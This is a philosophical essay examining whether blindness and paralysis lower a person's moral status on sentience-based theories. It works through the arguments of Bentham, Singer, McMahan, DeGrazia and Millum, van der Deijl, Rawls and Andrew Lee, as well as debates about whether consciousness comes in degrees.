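# Blindness, Physical Disability and Moral Value: How Sentience-Based Accounts of Moral Status Handle Them

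## What the question means: moral status, sentience and kinds of disability

A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. On the usual view, humans and dogs have moral status and cups do not. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. One answer is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure, pain and fear. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the best-known statement of this view in 1789, when he wrote that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer. Many writers on animal ethics still hold this view.

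Sentience-based accounts, on which moral status depends on what a being can experience, raise the question of whether people who cannot see, cannot walk or, in rare cases, cannot feel pain have less of it. Blindness and paralysis do not lower a person's moral status, but explaining why takes some care, partly because "moral value" and "sentience" each have several meanings. A claim that is true in one sense can be mistaken for a different claim in another.

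### Four meanings of "moral value"

A woman drives a city bus until she loses her sight at forty. Her employer may say that she is now worth less to the company. That is a judgment about her usefulness to others, and it is true as far as driving goes. Her doctor may say that her life has got worse. That is a judgment about her level of well-being, meaning how well her life is going for her, and it may be true in the first year of blindness and false in the tenth. Her level of well-being differs from her capacity for well-being, which is how good or bad a life she is able to have, given her nature. A miserable year need not reduce that capacity. A neighbour may praise her patience or complain that she cheats at cards. That is a judgment about moral merit, the goodness or badness of her character and conduct.

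In *Moral Status*, the bioethicists DeGrazia and Millum (2021) define an individual as having moral status when moral agents have obligations about how they treat that individual, and have those obligations for the individual's sake. A thief who takes a blind woman's white cane wrongs her. A vandal who smashes a bus also acts wrongly, but he wrongs its owner, because a bus cannot be wronged.

Treating one of these judgments as evidence for another can lead to mistakes. Someone who says "She can't work any more, so she matters less" is inferring lower moral status from reduced usefulness, which requires the extra premise that people matter only so far as they are useful. Few people who say such things would accept that premise if they had to apply it to everyone too old or too ill to work. DeGrazia and Millum use "moral status" for the way a being matters apart from its instrumental value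 to others, so becoming less useful cannot by itself lower a person's moral status.

Courage in coping with a disability doesn't raise a person's moral status, though people who admire how the woman has coped sometimes talk as if it did. If it did, a blind man who coped badly would have a lower status than she does, and so would a sighted coward. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) discussed the goodness of just and benevolent people separately from the basis of equality, and he held that treating people as equals requires no assessment of their intrinsic worth.

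The step from well-being to status is harder to spot because well-being does matter morally. DeGrazia and Millum hold that comparable interests count equally, whoever has them. If the woman and her sighted neighbour both have a moderate toothache, the two pains matter equally, however well or badly the rest of each life is going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* also warns against inferring that one individual has higher status than another because there is more reason to save them. On the views of the philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer, death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals, so there is much stronger reason to save the human than a rabbit. The difference in what each stands to lose could explain this even if both had the same moral status. McMahan also describes a common belief that killing an old person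 is as wrong as killing a young one, although the young person loses far more.

Moral status can also be confused with social standing. A shop assistant who speaks to the blind woman's companion instead of to her treats her as an inferior, very likely without holding any view about moral status. Barclay (2023) argues in *Cognitive Disability and Social Inequality* that the unjust treatment of people with cognitive disabilities is largely of this kind, and that theories of moral status have limited relevance to it. If she is right, showing that disabled people have equal moral status would leave much of the injustice they face unaddressed.

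Many philosophers also think that moral status has a highest grade, called full moral status, which people normally accord to adult human beings without intellectual disabilities. Its core is a very strong presumption against killing a being that has it, experimenting on that being or directly making it suffer, even for a greater good. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help the being and to treat it fairly. All who have full moral status have it equally. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their total effect on welfare, can mostly do without the notion, because for them a being counts to the extent that its interests enter the total. Everyone else can ask whether the bus driver has moral status at all and whether hers is full. Any real doubt would have to be about the second question.

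### Three senses of "sentience"

According to the essay *What is sentience?*, in ordinary English a sentient being is one that can feel or perceive, and perceiving works through sight, hearing, smell, touch and taste. This can suggest that sentience means having working sense organs. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *Sentience and Moral Status* that some writers use the word for sensory capacity or mere responsiveness to surroundings, with or without any experience. In that sense, a smoke alarm or a plant whose roots grow towards water might be sentient.

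Philosophers more often use "sentience" in one of two other senses, which Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, call broad and narrow. In the broad sense, sentience is phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences of any kind, so that there is something it is like to be that individual. Seeing a patch of grey counts, and so does working through a sum in one's head, whether or not either is pleasant. In the narrow sense, sentience is the capacity for valenced experience, or experience that feels good or bad to the one who has it. Browning and Birch's examples include pain, anxiety, boredom, thirst, comfort and joy. This is the sense that usually matters in debates about animal welfare, and the one DeGrazia and Millum adopt. On their definition, a creature that could feel only pain would still be sentient.

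Valenced experience doesn't require a working sense organ. Some amputees feel pain in a limb they no longer have. *What is sentience?* describes a hypothetical mind with no body that could be happy or sad despite having no sense organs. A plant, by contrast, responds to its surroundings but, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing.

When philosophers say that moral status rests on sentience, they mean the capacity to feel. Someone who knows only the everyday meaning might take sentience to be having senses, and wrongly conclude that a blind woman, with four senses where others have five, is less sentient and counts for less. Whether losing sight also changes how much a person can feel is a further question, which counting senses cannot answer. The everyday mixture of feeling and perceiving also appears in legislation. In 2019 the Australian Capital Territory amended its animal welfare law to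 recognise animals as sentient beings "able to subjectively feel and perceive the world around them".

The term "sentientism", for the view that all and only sentient individuals have moral status, is loose in the same way. The animal rights activist Richard Ryder introduced it, and in the passage Chalmers quotes, Ryder first treats "conscious" and "sentient" as equivalent and then describes pleasure and pain as the two poles of consciousness. Chalmers therefore splits the view in two. According to consciousness sentientism, a being has moral status if and only if it can be conscious. According to affective sentientism, the being must also be able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Chalmers is sympathetic to consciousness sentientism and thinks affective sentientism is close to obviously false. DeGrazia and Millum defend a version of affective sentientism, arguing that only a being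 for whom things can feel better or worse has interests.

The two versions differ only over a being that is conscious but could never enjoy or mind anything. The blind bus driver can do both, so she has moral status on either version. That does not by itself establish that she has full moral status. DeGrazia and Millum think that sentience is enough for moral status, but that strong rights against being sacrificed for the greater good generally depend on more, such as a sense of one's own life as a continuing story.

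### Physical, sensory and intellectual disability

A physical disability, in the strict sense, limits what a person can do with the body, as paralysis does after a spinal injury. A sensory disability limits sight, hearing or another sense. People often call both "physical", and for many moral purposes this does no harm, but the two can affect experience differently. Blindness removes a whole kind of perception, while paralysis mainly removes the power to move, often with some loss of bodily feeling. How far either restricts a person's life also depends on the surroundings. A bus driver who goes blind will manage much better in a city with audible crossings and an employer willing to retrain her.

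Intellectual disability, which some writers call cognitive disability, is a substantial limitation of reasoning, learning and everyday adaptive skills. One definition uses how far a person's intelligence test score falls below the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* favors a functional definition, based on what the person can do both intellectually and in daily life, because it examines whether missing cognitive functions matter morally, and a test score is a poor guide to that. It also warns that functional assessments can overlook abilities, especially in people who do not speak.

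A person may have several kinds of disability, and observers easily mistake one kind for another. Someone with cerebral palsy whose speech is hard to follow may have no intellectual disability. The distinction between intellectual and other disabilities matters because many philosophers tie full moral status to self-awareness or practical reasoning. Such theories raise hard questions about some people with severe intellectual disabilities, but not about the bus driver, who reasons, plans and remembers as she did when she could see.

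### Thresholds, ranges and degrees

Sentience, like rationality, seems to come in degrees, so a theory that bases moral status on it needs a rule for how the degree of sentience determines status. On a scalar view, status rises and falls with that degree. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, a recent paper, gives the example of the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who holds that an elephant's interests matter more than a lizard's comparable interests because the elephant is more sentient.

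The main alternative uses a threshold, a minimum amount that a being must have to get a certain status. Its defenders usually add that amounts above the minimum make no difference. Rawls called a property that works like this a range property, and gave the example of being inside a circle. If a circle of radius 1 is centred on the origin of a graph, the point (0, 0) is at the centre and (0.6, 0.6) is about 0.85 from it, but both are equally inside the circle. The point (1, 1) is outside because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

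Rawls used the circle to explain moral personality rather than sentience. This range property consists of the capacity to form a conception of one's own good and the capacity for a sense of justice, each to a certain minimum degree. People differ in how well they apply principles of justice, but Rawls treated greater skill as a natural asset like any other talent, which brings no greater claim to basic liberties. Andersson (2022), in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, stresses that the account covers only distributive justice, the fair terms on which people cooperate. Rawls said he was giving no theory of how to treat animals, although he thought their capacity for pleasure and pain clearly imposes duties of compassion. A sentientist who wants to use the circle therefore needs a separate reason for thinking that sentience works the same way. Critics complain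 that even Rawls gave too little reason for ignoring differences inside the range.

A threshold alone does not secure equality. Suppose sentience could be scored from 0 to 100, full moral status began at 20, and one person scored 70 and another 80. If full moral status is a range property, the two are equals. But a theorist could accept the threshold and still hold that status rises with sentience above it, so that both people outrank everything below 20 and the person with 80 outranks the person with 70. The person with 80 would also have higher status on a scalar view with no threshold. Blindness could therefore lower someone's status by this route only if it reduced the person's sentience and status depended on the amount of sentience even among people who have plenty of it.

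### Where the debate stands

People in the past routinely denied full moral status, or any at all, to the physically disabled, as well as to foreigners, racial minorities and women, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the grounds of moral status. Explicit denials on principle are now rare. The encyclopedia's entry on cognitive disability reports encountering "no serious philosopher" who assigns a lower moral status to people who are blind, deaf or paralysed, or who have frequent depression or hallucinations. The newest works it cites date from 2016 and 2017, so it is not evidence about the last decade, but nothing in the more recent literature on thresholds or sentience suggests that this has changed.

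Even when it is clear what philosophers assert, their theories may imply something different, and the same writers mention two positions that critics regard as inconsistent with equal status. The first is Rawls's exclusion of people with physical disabilities from the original position, the imagined agreement from which he derived his principles of justice, on the assumption that they are not fully cooperating members of society. This seems to conflict with his own account of equality, which depends on having a conception of the good and a sense of justice. Blindness and paralysis take away neither, so by that test the bus driver has the same claim to justice as her passengers. The second is the defence of quality adjustment in health care, in which planners deciding who gets scarce treatment discount the life-years of people with disabilities to reflect a supposedly lower quality of life.

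Defenders of both positions insist that they accept equal moral status. Their critics reply, in effect, that a person can accept equal status in principle and still deny it in practice. Who is right depends on whether giving someone a smaller share, or rating her quality of life lower, amounts to rating her lower as a person.

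## Two arguments that bodily impairment does not lower moral status

Philosophers give different reasons for thinking that blindness and paralysis leave moral status unchanged. Some argue that moral status depends only on sentience, and people who cannot see or walk can still suffer and enjoy things. Others claim only that moral status depends on the mind in some way, so a disability that leaves the mind intact does not change a person's moral status. The argument from sentience also explains who has moral status and why, but the second argument assumes less, so more philosophers can accept it.

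### The argument from sentience

Bentham asked his question about suffering in a passage on animals, in chapter XVII of *The Principles of Morals and Legislation*. The French, he wrote, had already discovered that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor, and people might one day see that the number of legs, the hairiness of the skin and the presence of a tail are equally poor reasons. He also rejected reason and speech as dividing lines. A grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, he argued, and even if it were not, what matters would still be whether it can suffer. Bentham was not writing about disabled people, but his point carries over to them, because a severed spinal cord or a damaged optic nerve does not settle whether someone can suffer any more than the number of legs does.

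Singer (2011) argues in *Practical Ethics* that the capacity for suffering or enjoyment is not an arbitrary criterion, because a being without it has no interests at all. A being can lack language or mathematical ability and still have interests. A stone has no interest in not being kicked along the road, because nothing that happens to it affects its welfare, but a mouse does have an interest in not being tormented. In his earlier *Animal Liberation*, Singer called sentience, by which he meant the capacity to suffer or experience enjoyment, "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others".

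Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, quotes that sentence and sets out the reasoning behind sentientism in four steps. He uses "welfare" to mean well-being.

1. To have moral status is to have interests that matter morally.
2. The interests that matter morally are welfare interests, meaning interests in how one's own life goes.
3. Only a sentient being can have welfare interests.
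4. Every sentient being has welfare interests.

Steps 1 to 3 imply that anything not sentient, such as a stone or a radio, lacks moral status. Steps 1, 2 and 4 imply that everything sentient has it, but only if step 1 defines moral status so that having interests that matter is sufficient for it as well as necessary. In *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2020) explicitly assumes that having interests is both necessary and sufficient for moral status. He argues that a being that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences has a quality of life and therefore has interests.

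Critics of step 3 point to goods such as knowledge and achievement, which a being might have without being conscious. A computer, for example, seems to have knowledge. Critics also attack step 4, because van der Deijl uses "sentient" to mean phenomenally conscious. Kagan imagines a creature whose only experience is an occasional experience of blue, and it is hard to see what could be good or bad for it. Neither dispute affects the blind woman, who has ordinary pains and pleasures.

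One of van der Deijl's own cases does involve an illness. It has left Constanze conscious but feeling no pleasure, and the good and bad in her experience add up to zero. If people had moral status because their consciousness was valuable to them, Constanze would have none, yet anyone who could easily cure her and refused would plainly wrong her. He thinks basing status on the capacity for welfare does not solve the problem. If the capacity covers only what someone can feel now, Constanze lacks it, but if it also covers what someone could come to feel, a frozen embryo has it too, though it is not conscious. He therefore replaces steps 2 to 4 with two claims: the individuals whose interests matter morally are exactly those with a level of welfare, and those are exactly the sentient ones. Constanze has a neutral level of welfare, while a stone has no level. On this version, a person's moral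 status does not depend on how good or bad her life feels.

### The same toothache

Van der Deijl notes that moral status in this basic sense carries no specific rights, such as a right to life. It also leaves open how much each individual counts. Singer partly answers that question with the principle of equal consideration of interests, which requires people to give equal weight to the like interests of everyone their actions affect. He compares the principle to a pair of scales that tips towards a stronger interest, or towards several interests combined, regardless of whose they are.

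Suppose that the woman who lost her sight at forty and her sighted neighbour both wake with toothache, and that each pain is a 6 on a ten-point scale. The only dentist on duty has one appointment left. The reason to treat either patient is how bad the pain is, so neither has the better claim, and the dentist could decide by tossing a coin. Now suppose the dentist believed that a blind person's pain should count for a tenth less. The woman's 6 would count as 5.4. If her neighbour's pain were only 5.5, the dentist would have to treat him first, although the woman was in more pain. Singer argues that discounting someone's pain because of race is arbitrary, and asks why one should not equally pick on people born in a leap year. He says the principle of equal consideration of interests also rules out discrimination on grounds of physical or intellectual disability, except where the disability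 is relevant to the interest at stake. Eyesight is not relevant to the interest in relief from toothache, so the exception does not apply here.

The two pains may not be the same. *Focus on pain in the blind* (Mancini, 2013) describes experiments in which Slimani and colleagues compared people blind from birth with sighted volunteers. The blind participants found heat and cold painful at milder temperatures and rated laser pulses as more painful, although they were no better at detecting harmless warmth and cold. The result held in both an Italian and a Danish group. A later study, *Pain Perception Is Increased in Congenital but Not Late Onset Blindness*, found no such difference in people who had lost their sight at six or older, though its sample was of medium size. These studies tested heat and cold, not toothache. If they are a guide, the woman who went blind at forty feels about what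 her neighbour feels, while someone blind from birth might feel a 7 where he feels a 6. Equal consideration would then give more weight to the pain of the person blind from birth because it is worse, without giving that person a higher moral status.

The same pain can also harm one person more than another. If a woman crosses roads by listening to the traffic, a bad toothache may ruin her concentration and keep her at home. That further harm to her should be counted too. McMahan, in *Suffering and Moral Status*, points out that claims about equal suffering hold only when such considerations are equal.

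Equal consideration also does not always lead to equal treatment. Singer imagines an earthquake that leaves one victim in agony with a crushed leg and another in slight pain with a gashed thigh. A rescuer with two shots of morphine should give both to the victim with the crushed leg, because even the second shot relieves more pain there than it would for the other victim. The same reasoning leads Singer to say that society is generally justified in spending more on disabled people, whose needs are often central to their lives. The right to attend a university is of little use to a student who cannot climb the stairs to its library. Singer thinks a fire service may turn down a wheelchair user for a job fighting fires, but this is no reason to give that person's interests less weight.

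The principle can also favour the person who is already better off. In another of Singer's examples, one victim has lost a leg and may lose a toe from the other foot, while a second victim may lose a leg. Rescuers have supplies for only one. Singer would treat the second victim, even though this leaves the more disabled victim worse off still. He gives her interests full weight, but her interest in keeping a toe is smaller than the other victim's interest in keeping a leg.

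Equal consideration therefore protects disabled people less than it first appears to. It also covers many animals, so a dog with a toothache of intensity 6 has the same claim to relief as the two neighbours, other things being equal. That may be right about pain, but most people believe the blind woman also has a much stronger claim not to be killed than a dog, and the principle alone does not explain why.

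McMahan doubts that Singer's principle of equal consideration is right even about pain. He imagines a being that feels pleasure and pain but has no memory, desires, intentions or hopes, and he finds it plausible that its suffering matters less than equal suffering in a person. He considers whether a person's moral status multiplies the reason to prevent that person's suffering. If the multiplier were 2, a pain with a badness of 90 would count as 180 in a person, while a pain of 100 in the simpler being would still count as 100. Even if he is right and Singer's principle fails, the toothaches of the blind woman and her neighbour count equally, because each has a badness of 6 and each is doubled. McMahan thinks the multiplier depends on the sufferer's psychological nature, and both of them remember, plan and hope. Their equality therefore does not depend on Singer's principle or on the claim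 that sentience is all that matters.

### The intact-mind argument

The more general argument can be set out in numbered steps.

1. Moral status depends only on the mind, so two individuals with the same mental life have the same moral status.
2. Some physical disabilities leave a person's mental life intact.
3. Without the disability, the person would have full moral status.
4. Therefore the person has full moral status with the disability.

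Someone who thinks that sentience alone grounds moral status must accept premise 1, since sentience is a feature of the mind. But a person can also accept premise 1 and think that sentience matters much less than self-awareness, or does not matter at all. Premise 1 is therefore weaker than the claim that sentience alone grounds moral status, and the argument is more secure because there are fewer ways for the premise to be false. However, the intact-mind argument only compares a person with a disability to the same person without it, so it cannot be used to identify who has moral status.

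McMahan's theory of moral status is far from Singer's principle, but it leads to the same conclusion. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation* (2009), he recalls asking his students why it would be worse to kill one of them than one of the squirrels outside the window. They cited self-consciousness, planning for the future, telling right from wrong, language and rationality. He could not remember any student answering that humans belong to the human species or have immortal souls. McMahan thinks the students were right that humans have a higher status because of their higher psychological capacities, and he infers that people whose disabilities are only physical must have the same moral status as everyone else. The students' answers are weak evidence about morality, but McMahan's agreement about physical disability is more telling. His main purpose in the paper was to question the equal status of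 people with the most severe intellectual disabilities, so he was willing to reach unpopular conclusions about status.

Other theories that tie moral status to the mind imply the same conclusion. *Should Parents be able to Request Non-Resuscitation* sets out the view that killing a person is wrong because persons conceive of themselves as existing into the future and have desires about that future. The blind woman does both. Rawls also based equality on two mental capacities.

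The intact-mind argument depends on a factual claim, that a person's mind is the same with and without the disability, and Singer has a reason to be wary of such arguments. He doubts that all humans possess any morally significant property equally. He imagines a society in which people who score above 125 on an intelligence test own those who score below 100, and argues that anyone who bases equality on equal intelligence, or on any similar matter of fact, has no good answer to that society, because the differences between people are real. He concludes that equality is an ethical principle about how to weigh interests. Disabled people make this especially clear, he argues, since by definition they lack some ability that most people have. If a disability does affect a person's mind, the intact-mind argument fails in that case, but Singer's principle still applies.

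We can test Premise 1 by holding the mind fixed and changing the body. Imagine two women sitting in armchairs, listening to the same radio play with the same thoughts and feelings. One has damage to the nerves that drive her leg muscles, but she has normal feeling in her legs. Neither tries to stand up, so their experience matches throughout. If a burglar comes in and hits both of them, it is hard to believe that he wrongs one less than the other, because the difference would have to come from nerve fibres that neither was using.

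Van der Deijl describes a similar case in which the difference lies in the brain. El must stay awake during an operation and can choose between treatments that prevent all good or bad feeling until it is over. One is a drug that suppresses the brain centres that produce such feeling. In another, doctors remove those centres and later put them back in exactly the same state. El's experience during the operation would be the same either way, and van der Deijl finds little reason to think she would keep her moral status with the drug but lose it with the removal. He uses the case against theories that base status on internal capacities, but it also supports premise 1. If how the body produces an experience makes no difference to status, a difference in the legs that does not affect experience should make none either.

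Both cases are limited because real disabilities nearly always change what a person experiences. The woman with the nerve damage, for example, will notice the difference as soon as she tries to get a cup of tea. Anyone who relies on these cases must therefore say which mental changes affect moral status.

### Two objections

A person's abilities, moods and plans develop through moving, touching and perceiving, so a critic may say that every bodily disability affects the mind in some way. The critic could point to the raised sensitivity to pain in people blind from birth. Some people go further and claim that the capacities which give humans their moral status can only arise in a human brain inside a human body. *Response to the ISSCR guidelines on human–animal chimera research* discusses this claim because scientists put human cells into animals' brains and need to know what might result.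 It replies that human brains and bodies already vary enormously among people who have full moral status. Some people cannot see or hear. One 44-year-old man had a successful career as a civil servant, although his brain formed a thin layer around a large fluid-filled chamber and more than half the usual volume was missing.

That reply shows that the relevant capacities can arise in very different bodies. The body may still affect the mind, but this is compatible with the intact-mind argument, because under premise 1 a bodily change can affect status only by changing the mind. A critic must then find a mental change that is relevant to status, and a different source of pleasure is not one. The American lawyer Harriet McBryde Johnson, who used a power chair, wrote in *Unspeakable Conversations* (2003) that strangers told her they would kill themselves if they had to live like her. She used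 to answer that she enjoyed her life and that zooming along the muggy streets in her chair was a great sensual pleasure. Johnson speaks only for herself, but her body and her chair had plainly shaped her pleasures without taking away her capacity for pleasure.

A critic may instead deny that moral status rests only on the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts on which every human being has full moral status because they belong to the human species. People who think mental capacities matter may also leave room for other grounds. *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status* uses the term "psychological moral patiency" for moral status based on psychological capacities, and takes no position on whether there is any other kind.

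If there are other grounds, premise 1 is false as it stands, but it is easy to repair. McMahan remarks that if people with the most severe intellectual disabilities share everyone else's moral status, then high psychological capacities may be sufficient for that status but cannot be necessary. The intact-mind argument needs only sufficiency, so premise 1 can be changed to the claim that a mind like a typical adult's is enough for full moral status. Species membership can then be a further ground without threatening the status of anyone who already qualifies. It would not count against the blind woman in any case, since she is as human as her neighbour.

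Bodily impairment would lower moral status on a theory that required a normal body for full status, whatever the mind is like. A theorist might come close to this by basing status on agency and counting only bodily movement as agency. But a paralysed man who decides to sell his house and tells his solicitor to do it has acted, and it would be strange to say he counts for less than a man who signs the papers himself.

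### What "intact" has to mean

Paralysis fits premise 2 fairly well. A serious spinal injury often removes feeling as well as movement below the injury, but the person still sees, hears, tastes, thinks and worries. Total blindness is different, because it removes a whole kind of experience. McMahan (1996) wrote in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* that people born blind miss certain dimensions of well-being, since they cannot take in an Alpine landscape or appreciate a painting. Whether or not this lowers their overall capacity for well-being, it makes the word "intact" unclear, and the word has at least three possible meanings.

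Saying that a person's mind is intact could mean that she has the same capacity to feel good and bad. This meaning suits Singer and DeGrazia, who use "sentience" in the narrow sense. A woman who has gone blind can still be in pain, bored, amused or delighted, so her mind is intact in this sense even though a sunset no longer delights her. She has lost one source of pleasure, much as someone who loses the sense of smell no longer enjoys coffee in the same way.

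It could mean that the person has the same powers of thought, such as reasoning, memory, planning and self-awareness. McMahan and, in a different way, Rawls are concerned with these capacities. The woman who drove a bus can still work out a timetable and decide what to do with her redundancy money, although losing her sight has changed what she must think about and how she gets information.

Finally, "intact" could mean that no kind of experience is missing. Blindness from birth fails this test outright. Blindness at forty also fails it, although the woman may still remember and picture colours. The loss of feeling that often comes with paralysis fails it too.

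A theorist must use the same meaning in both premises. Someone who says that moral status depends on the range of a person's experience cannot support premise 2 by saying that blind people reason as well as anyone else. On that theory, premise 2 is false of blindness, and the intact-mind argument gives no reason to think that the blind woman's status equals her neighbour's.

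## Whether losing a sense makes a person less sentient

The woman who lost her sight at forty no longer sees faces, traffic lights or the colour of her front door. It is natural to say that she is less conscious, or less sentient, than she was. In the narrow sense of "sentience", this would mean that she had lost some of her capacity to feel good and bad. In the broad sense, it would mean that she had less phenomenal consciousness, and philosophers disagree about whether one conscious person can have less of that than another.

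### Conscious of less, or less conscious?

Doctors who assess patients after brain injuries often speak of levels of consciousness, on a scale from coma to full wakefulness. The philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen criticised this idea in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), using blindness as one example. They argued that a sighted person may be conscious of more objects and properties than a blind person without being more conscious.

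One of their reasons is that being conscious means having a subjective point of view, and a person cannot have one to a greater or lesser degree. The bus driver's point of view takes in less than it did, but she has one no less than before. In Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016), Hohwy said that "You're always either conscious or not conscious", and that what varies is how much a person is conscious of and what she does with that consciousness. The article recommends asking what a patient with a severe brain injury is conscious of, for example whether she hears her family's voices or only unintelligible noise.

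The three also argued that a single scale must rank every pair of conscious states, and that many pairs can't easily be ranked. Someone having a vivid nightmare has rich imagery and strong fear but no idea where she is. A drowsy bus passenger knows where she is and notices her stop, but little else is going on in her mind. It is hard to say which state is higher, and there may be no answer.

That argument works less well for blindness than for nightmares. A week after losing her sight, the bus driver has not yet learned to get more from her other senses. The day before the loss, she could hear, touch, smell and think about everything she can now, and she could also see. If any two people can be ranked by how conscious they are, she ranks lower now than she did then. The claim that she is no less conscious therefore has to rest on the idea that having a point of view is all or nothing.

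### Lee's case for degrees

Andrew Lee, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has become the main defender of the view that consciousness comes in degrees, though he began closer to the other side. In *Does sentience come in degrees?* (2020), where "sentience" means phenomenal consciousness, he pointed out that many aspects of experience come in degrees, including its intensity, duration, complexity and precision, and the number of different experiences an organism can have. He advised talking about those aspects directly and avoiding "degrees of sentience" until someone could explain what the phrase meant. That advice suits the case of the blind woman, who can have fewer different experiences than before, since she no longer sees colours, but whose headaches are as intense and last as long as they did.

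In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee (2023) rejected the best-known objections to the idea that consciousness comes in degrees. He concluded that most theories of consciousness imply that it does, although the answer depends on which theory is true.

He replies to the worry about ranking with an analogy to size, which varies in several ways and still comes in degrees. A suitcase measuring 80 by 40 by 20 centimetres is taller than one measuring 60 by 50 by 25, but the shorter one is bigger, at 75,000 cubic centimetres against 64,000. Health and athleticism are like size in this way, although there is no agreed formula for either. Some pairs of people are hard to rank for athleticism, but it does not follow that no one is more athletic than anyone else.

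On Lee's account, the idea that a point of view is all or nothing confuses whether something is conscious with how conscious it is. Similarly, everything either has mass or does not, but some things have more mass than others. In *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue that the word "conscious" sometimes works as a minimal-standard gradable adjective, which applies to anything with more than none of some quality. "Wet" is a familiar example, since any water makes a towel wet, but one wet towel can be wetter than another. If they are right, "Is she less conscious than before?" is a meaningful question, but a fact about an English adjective cannot settle its answer.

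Whether losing a sense makes a person less sentient depends on what would count as an amount of consciousness. Three conditions for this come from Lee's *The Light & the Room*, which discusses the common metaphor that for a conscious being "the lights are on inside".

1. The proposed property must itself come in amounts.
2. A being must have more than none of it exactly when there is something it is like to be that being.
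3. It must be an amount of what consciousness is, and not merely of some feature that conscious beings have. Trees vary in height and in number of leaves, but an oak is not more of a tree than a hawthorn.

The second condition rules out measuring consciousness by the size of the room. An unlit room still has a size, so this measure would attribute some consciousness to a being that feels nothing.

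Lee uses the metaphor to separate two things that people call consciousness. The light is subjectivity, which is whatever makes a being feel some way at all. The lit room is phenomenal character, which is what being that individual feels like. Two beings can have the same subjectivity but different phenomenal character. Blindness changes phenomenal character, since being the bus driver feels very different now. Lee thinks it is hard to make sense of one way of feeling being greater than another, so being more or less conscious is best understood as a difference in subjectivity. Whether blindness reduces subjectivity depends on what subjectivity is, and the leading theories of consciousness disagree about that.

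On global workspace theory, a being is conscious because it has a central system that makes information available to memory, reasoning and other mental processes. A blind person still has that system, with different information in it. *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the philosophy site Brains, describes this sharing of information as all or nothing in humans, because brain activity either passes the threshold that triggers it or does not. On that version of the theory, a blind person and a sighted person are equally conscious. The theory is harder to apply to other species, such as pigeons, because the systems that receive the information in other animals resemble ours more closely in some respects than in others.

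Higher-order theories give a similar result. They hold that a being is conscious when it has a special awareness of its own mental states. Someone who cannot see has fewer visual states to be aware of, but Lee identifies the light with the awareness, not with the states it is directed at.

### Counting experiences

Atomism is the theory least favourable to the blind woman. It holds that a person's experience at any moment consists of many small experiences, each conscious in its own right. If being conscious just is having at least one of these atoms, then someone with more atoms has more of what consciousness is. The number of atoms also meets Lee's other two conditions, since it comes in amounts and is zero exactly when there is no experience.

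Suppose a sighted person listening to the radio with her eyes open has 100 atomic experiences, of which 40 are visual. The other 60 include sounds, touches, smells, thoughts and feelings. With her eyes closed, she might keep 5 of the 40, such as an experience of reddish darkness. Suppose the blind woman has no visual experiences. Finally, suppose an animal has everything the sighted person has, plus another 20 experiences from sensing electric fields, as a platypus does. These figures are all invented to show how the theory works.

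| Individual | Visual | Other familiar experiences | Electric sense | Total now | Most it can have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted person, eyes open | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Sighted person, eyes closed | 5 | 60 | 0 | 65 | 100 |
| Blind woman | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Animal with an extra sense | 40 | 60 | 20 | 120 | 120 |

On these figures, the blind woman is less conscious than her sighted neighbour. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen's claim about blindness is therefore not true by definition. It is false if atomism is true and nothing makes up for the lost visual experiences.

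By the same figures, the sighted neighbour becomes much less conscious whenever he closes his eyes to listen to a string quartet, and is then only five atoms ahead of the blind woman. Few people would think he had lost anything of moral importance. An atomist can avoid this by counting the experiences a person is able to have, which keeps the neighbour at 100 throughout. The blind woman then stays at 60, but the animal with the electric sense, at 120, is more conscious than any human being. Anyone who hoped to use the count to rank sighted people above blind people must also rank that animal above sighted people.

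Counting the atoms is difficult too. The experience of a cloudless sky might be one atom, or one for every point of blue that a person can tell apart from its neighbours. If vision contributes 4,000 atoms instead of 40, a short-sighted man loses hundreds or thousands of them when he takes off his glasses. If it contributes 4, blindness makes hardly any difference. Atomism does not specify which way of counting is right, and the size of the supposed gap between blind and sighted people depends on the choice.

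The assumption that the blind woman's other experiences stay at 60 is also doubtful. Blind people often pay closer attention to sounds and textures, and a practised Braille reader's fingertips pick up detail that a sighted person's would miss. If attention adds atoms, other senses may make up for some of the 40. Holists about consciousness raise a more basic objection. They think a sound or a colour is conscious only as part of a person's whole experience at the time, so they deny that there are any atoms to count.

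Even if atomism is true and the count is accurate, it measures phenomenal consciousness, not sentience in the narrow sense. Most of the 40 visual experiences are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, like seeing the grey of a pavement. The blind woman could lose all of them and still have a full capacity for pain, boredom and delight. Whether more consciousness, or more sentience, would bring higher moral status is a separate question.

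### Perceptual richness and evaluative richness

In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Jonathan Birch and the animal cognition researchers Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton offer a way to distinguish perceiving from feeling. They describe five dimensions along which conscious animals differ and reject a single scale of animal consciousness. They think that asking whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense".

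Perceptual richness is the level of detail with which an animal consciously perceives its surroundings. For vision, it consists of how much the animal takes in at once, how small a difference it can notice, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. Richness is measured separately for each sense, so an animal has no overall score. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed visual ones. The blind woman's visual richness is now zero, but losing her sight does not by itself change her hearing, touch or smell.

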